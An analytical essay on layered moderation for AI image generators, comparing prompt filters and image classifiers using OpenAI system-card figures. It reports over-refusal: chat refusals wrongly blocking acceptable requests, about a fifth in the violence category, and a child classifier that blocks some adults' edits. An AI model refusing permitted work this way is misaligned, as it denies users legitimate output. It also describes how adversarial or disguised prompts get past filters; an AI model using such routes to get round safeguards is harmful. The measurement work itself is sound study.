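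Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. This mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. In total, there were 464 violations in 6,944 images, and the same subtraction gives the split.

| Pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break policy | 685 | 464 |
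| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |

The next table shows the percentage of these prohibited pictures that a service would have missed with one layer or with both. The last row is the product of the two separate rates, which is the percentage we would expect both layers to miss if their mistakes were independent. For instant mode, that is 0.228 × 0.127 = 0.029, or 2.9%.

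| Check | Missed in instant mode (%) | Missed in thinking mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer alone | 22.8 | 52.2 |
| Image layer alone | 12.7 | 23.1 |
| Both layers | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Both layers, if independent | 2.9 | 12.0 |

The image layer did better than the prompt layer in both modes, and the two together did much better than either alone. In instant mode, adding the prompt layer to the image layer cut the misses from 87 pictures to 27.

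The number of pictures that both layers missed was close to what would be expected if their misses were independent. In thinking mode, both layers missed 58 pictures, compared with an expected 56. In instant mode, they missed 27 instead of 20, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 20. A picture was therefore only slightly more likely to get past the image layer if its prompt had passed the prompt layer. In instant mode, the image layer caught 83 percent of the pictures whose prompts had passed and 89 percent of the others. In thinking mode, it caught 76 and 78 percent.

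That is good evidence for using both layers, but it is an average over many kinds of content, so both layers could still fail on the same few subjects.

In the calculation with a million requests, the output check needed a recall above 75 percent to let through fewer prohibited pictures than the prompt filter. OpenAI's image layer passed that mark easily in instant mode, with 87.3 percent, and barely in thinking mode, with 76.9 percent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose prompts with a high conditional risk, and its checks may perform differently on ordinary requests.

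### Why the prompt layer caught less in thinking mode

The prompt layer's recall was 77.2 percent in instant mode and 47.8 percent in thinking mode, with 95 percent margins of error of about 3 and 5 points. Chance can't explain the difference, even if the repeated prompts make the second margin somewhat too small.

One possible explanation is that the thinking model adds more content of its own. OpenAI says it turns a basic prompt into a well-researched picture, and some of what it adds could be prohibited. The prompt would then contain less evidence of the prohibited content, so a filter that reads the prompt would miss more.

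The other possibility is that thinking mode removes the cases that are easy to catch. OpenAI trained this model to turn adversarial requests into safe pictures, a technique it calls safe completions. If the model does this mostly with blatant requests, the violations that remain come from subtle ones, which the prompt layer is bad at catching.

The prompt layer's recall was much worse in thinking mode than in instant mode, but fewer prohibited pictures got past it. Per 1,000 images, violations from prompts that the layer would have refused fell from 170 in instant mode to 32 in thinking mode, a drop of 81 percent. Violations from prompts that it would have passed fell from 50 to 35, a drop of 30 percent.

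The removal of easy cases alone could explain this. The image layer's recall also fell, by about 10 points, as we would expect if the remaining pictures were subtler. If the thinking model had merely added obvious content that the prompt didn't mention, the image layer should have caught it as easily as before.

This favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Thinking mode might have made 30 of the 50 passable violations safe and added 15 new ones, for the same total of 35. The card gives no examples of the prompts behind the 464 pictures, but OpenAI could check by showing careful readers the prompts that passed, without the pictures. If the readers found the prohibited content in a prompt, then the prompt layer missed it.

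Many of the missed prompts are probably of that kind, in instant mode too. OpenAI wrote the prompts to get prohibited pictures, so a disguised request such as "a person in a birthday suit" counts as a miss if the classifiers fail to detect its meaning. Such a miss falls under route (a), where the request is still in the input. The 22.8 and 52.2 percent therefore measure how often the prompt layer failed, not how often the generative prior added something nobody had asked for.

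Prohibited images would have reached users at almost the same rate in both modes. The two layers together would have let through 27 of 3,112 images in instant mode (0.9 percent) and 58 of 6,944 in thinking mode (0.8 percent). Thinking mode produced fewer prohibited images, but its checks missed a larger share of them.

### What refusals cost

OpenAI also reports a "safe output" rate of 99.1 percent for instant mode. It counts both the 658 pictures that the layers caught and the 2,427 that broke no rule as safe. A service that refused every request would score 100 percent on this measure. The card has no figures on wrongful blocks, so readers can't tell how many of those 2,427 pictures the layers would also have stopped.

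OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator released in March 2025. In ChatGPT, users talk to a chat model, which either passes their request to the image generator or refuses. These chat refusals are a form of input moderation. OpenAI tested the system with and without them, and kept its prompt and output blocking on in both tests.

For each set of prompts, the "safe" columns show the percentage of the time the system avoided producing an image that broke policy, and the "accepted" columns show the percentage of the time it complied with a request that broke no rule.

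| Test prompts | Safe, no chat refusals | Safe, with chat refusals | Accepted, no chat refusals | Accepted, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 95.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| – erotic content | 97.1 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| – violence, abuse and hate | 91.4 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 79.5 |
| Written by a program | 96.9 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 83.0 |
| Reflecting real-world use | 92.9 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

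On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 percent but raised wrongful blocks from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. If the test contained equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable requests, the refusals added about five wrongful blocks for every unsafe picture they prevented. The same calculation gives more than 11 for the prompts written by a program.

Over-refusal was worst for violence, abuse and hate, where the system with chat refusals turned away a fifth of the acceptable requests. OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional settings, and hateful symbols in educational ones. Rules like these are hard to apply before the image exists. But chat refusals also improved safety most in this category, by almost four points, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI should have done without them.

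Both sets of adversarial prompts contain many borderline requests, which makes wrongful blocks look more common than most users would find them. On prompts meant to reflect real use, chat refusals raised the rate of wrongful blocks only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent. They also prevented little, raising the share of safe results by just 0.3 points.

In the last row, the system unexpectedly did worse at avoiding unsafe pictures on realistic prompts (92.9 percent) than on prompts from people trying to defeat it (95.5 percent). Perhaps realistic prompts look less suspicious and pass the checks more easily. The gap could also come from how OpenAI selected or graded the realistic prompts, since it drew them from its safety categories. OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference. The failure rate of about 7 percent on these prompts is not a believable rate of prohibited pictures for all ordinary requests.

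### Images 2.5 and the joint check

In September 2026, OpenAI released Images 2.5 and began analyzing uploaded pictures and prompts jointly to counter malicious edits. OpenAI compared two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. An unsafe picture would have reached the user for 1.64 percent of the prompts with Images 2.0, 1.09 percent with Sunburst, and 1.41 percent with Flare. Neither drop is statistically significant.

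The card doesn't give the number of prompts. The overall percentages fit about 1,280 or a multiple of that, and the category results make 2,560 most likely. If so, failures fell from 42 pictures with Images 2.0 to 28 with Sunburst. OpenAI's significance test uses only the prompts on which the two systems differed. For that drop not to be significant, about half of Sunburst's 28 failures must have come from prompts that Images 2.0 had handled safely, so chance probably plays a large part in which prompts fail.

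The joint check also can't be credited with any improvement, because the generator changed at the same time and OpenAI no longer reports the prompt and image layers separately. It instead sorts the prompts into those that led to a safe picture, those its checks blocked, and those that led to an unsafe picture on the user's screen. The prompts were adversarial, so the card again has no rate of wrongful blocks.

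The results by category are more informative. Sunburst's figures for two of them are very different:

| Category | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Unsafe picture shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |

On the generous assumption that every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe picture, the checks stopped 99 percent of unsafe pictures in the sexual category and 78 percent in the wrongdoing category. Users would have seen unsafe pictures more than five times as often in the wrongdoing category, even though most prompts there led to safe pictures. Nudity is usually easy to see, while a picture that explains how to commit a crime may look like any other diagram.

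Other category results are based on very few pictures. For extremism, the rate of unsafe pictures fell from 2.56 percent to zero. The first figure would match one unsafe picture from 39 prompts, so the whole improvement may be a single picture.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a separate card for the next version, Images 2.6, which came out in November.

### The case for checking the request

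Refusing a request before generation saves all the computation needed to make the image. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and the faster version of the new model needs at least six seconds for each. At that scale, it makes sense to refuse blatant requests early.

A user's purpose can also be clear from the request but not from the picture. When users asked Grok for the face behind a black box, they stated what they were doing, but the resulting picture showed only a face.

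Some images are also illegal as soon as they exist. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. An output check can stop a user from receiving such an image, but only after the service has made it. A service therefore has good reason to block these requests at the input, even if it also blocks many harmless ones.

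In March 2025, OpenAI banned edits to uploaded photographs that realistically showed a child. A classifier sorted the uploads, and OpenAI tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97 percent of the photorealistic children but only 77.6 percent of the photorealistic adults. About a fifth of the images that it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. Some young-looking adults therefore couldn't edit their own photographs.

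Input checks also matter for live video because they are the only checks that finish before viewers see anything. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the video company Runway's plan to send frames to a fast moderation model and halt the stream if the model finds a problem. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes led to a glimpse of nudity before the stream stopped. Runway gives no rates. It will also check the complete video before anyone can download or share it.

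### The case for checking the picture

OpenAI's measurements are the most direct reason to check the finished picture. The image layer caught more of the prohibited pictures in both modes, and it caught most of those whose prompts had passed.

The differences between the layers matter because OpenAI generates so many images. If one in 10,000 of its weekly images would break its rules without any checks, that would be 400,000 images a week. At the miss rates measured in instant mode, the prompt layer alone would let through about 91,000, the image layer alone 51,000, and both together 16,000. Only the proportions are meaningful, because the one in 10,000 is invented and real requests are mostly less devious than the test prompts.

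Wrongful blocks also increase with scale. If chat refusals still blocked an extra 0.3 percent of acceptable requests, as they did on realistic prompts in 2025, they would stop about 12 million pictures a week. An output check also wrongly blocks some images, but OpenAI has not published the rate.

Time and expense are weak arguments against checking generated images. Runway's moderation model takes less than half a second on average, so it would lengthen a six-second wait by less than a tenth. For smaller companies, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model for text and images that developers can use for free, up to a request limit. That model may not work as well as OpenAI's own image layer.

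A more serious problem is that an average recall can hide large differences between racial groups. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and published its performance by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups. If the test images are representative, a service that relied on this classifier would protect Black children much less well than other children. Rodriguez and colleagues think other companies' classifiers probably have similar gaps, but those companies don't publish such figures.

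Some abuse gets past both kinds of check. OpenAI acknowledges that people may use its generator to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise, and it relies on victims to report such pictures.

### Other companies

Google, xAI and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX models, do not appear to have published separate figures for each layer. Independent tests give only overall results. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that 52 percent of results from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe on the T2ISafety prompt set, compared with 40 percent for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 99.1 percent because the prompts and grading differ.

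XSafeAI also describes two models that differ much as OpenAI's two modes do. Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to make the pictures safer. Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through, and the pictures it then produces tend to be highly toxic. A good output check would help a model like Seedream more, since the check would have more prohibited pictures to catch and they would be easier to recognise.

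Outsiders can't easily repeat OpenAI's experiment on another company's system. When Hoag and colleagues tested copyrighted characters, they found that commercial services return the same error code for a blocked prompt and a blocked picture. Measuring both layers on the same pictures also requires generating the pictures that the prompt filter would have refused, which only the company can do.
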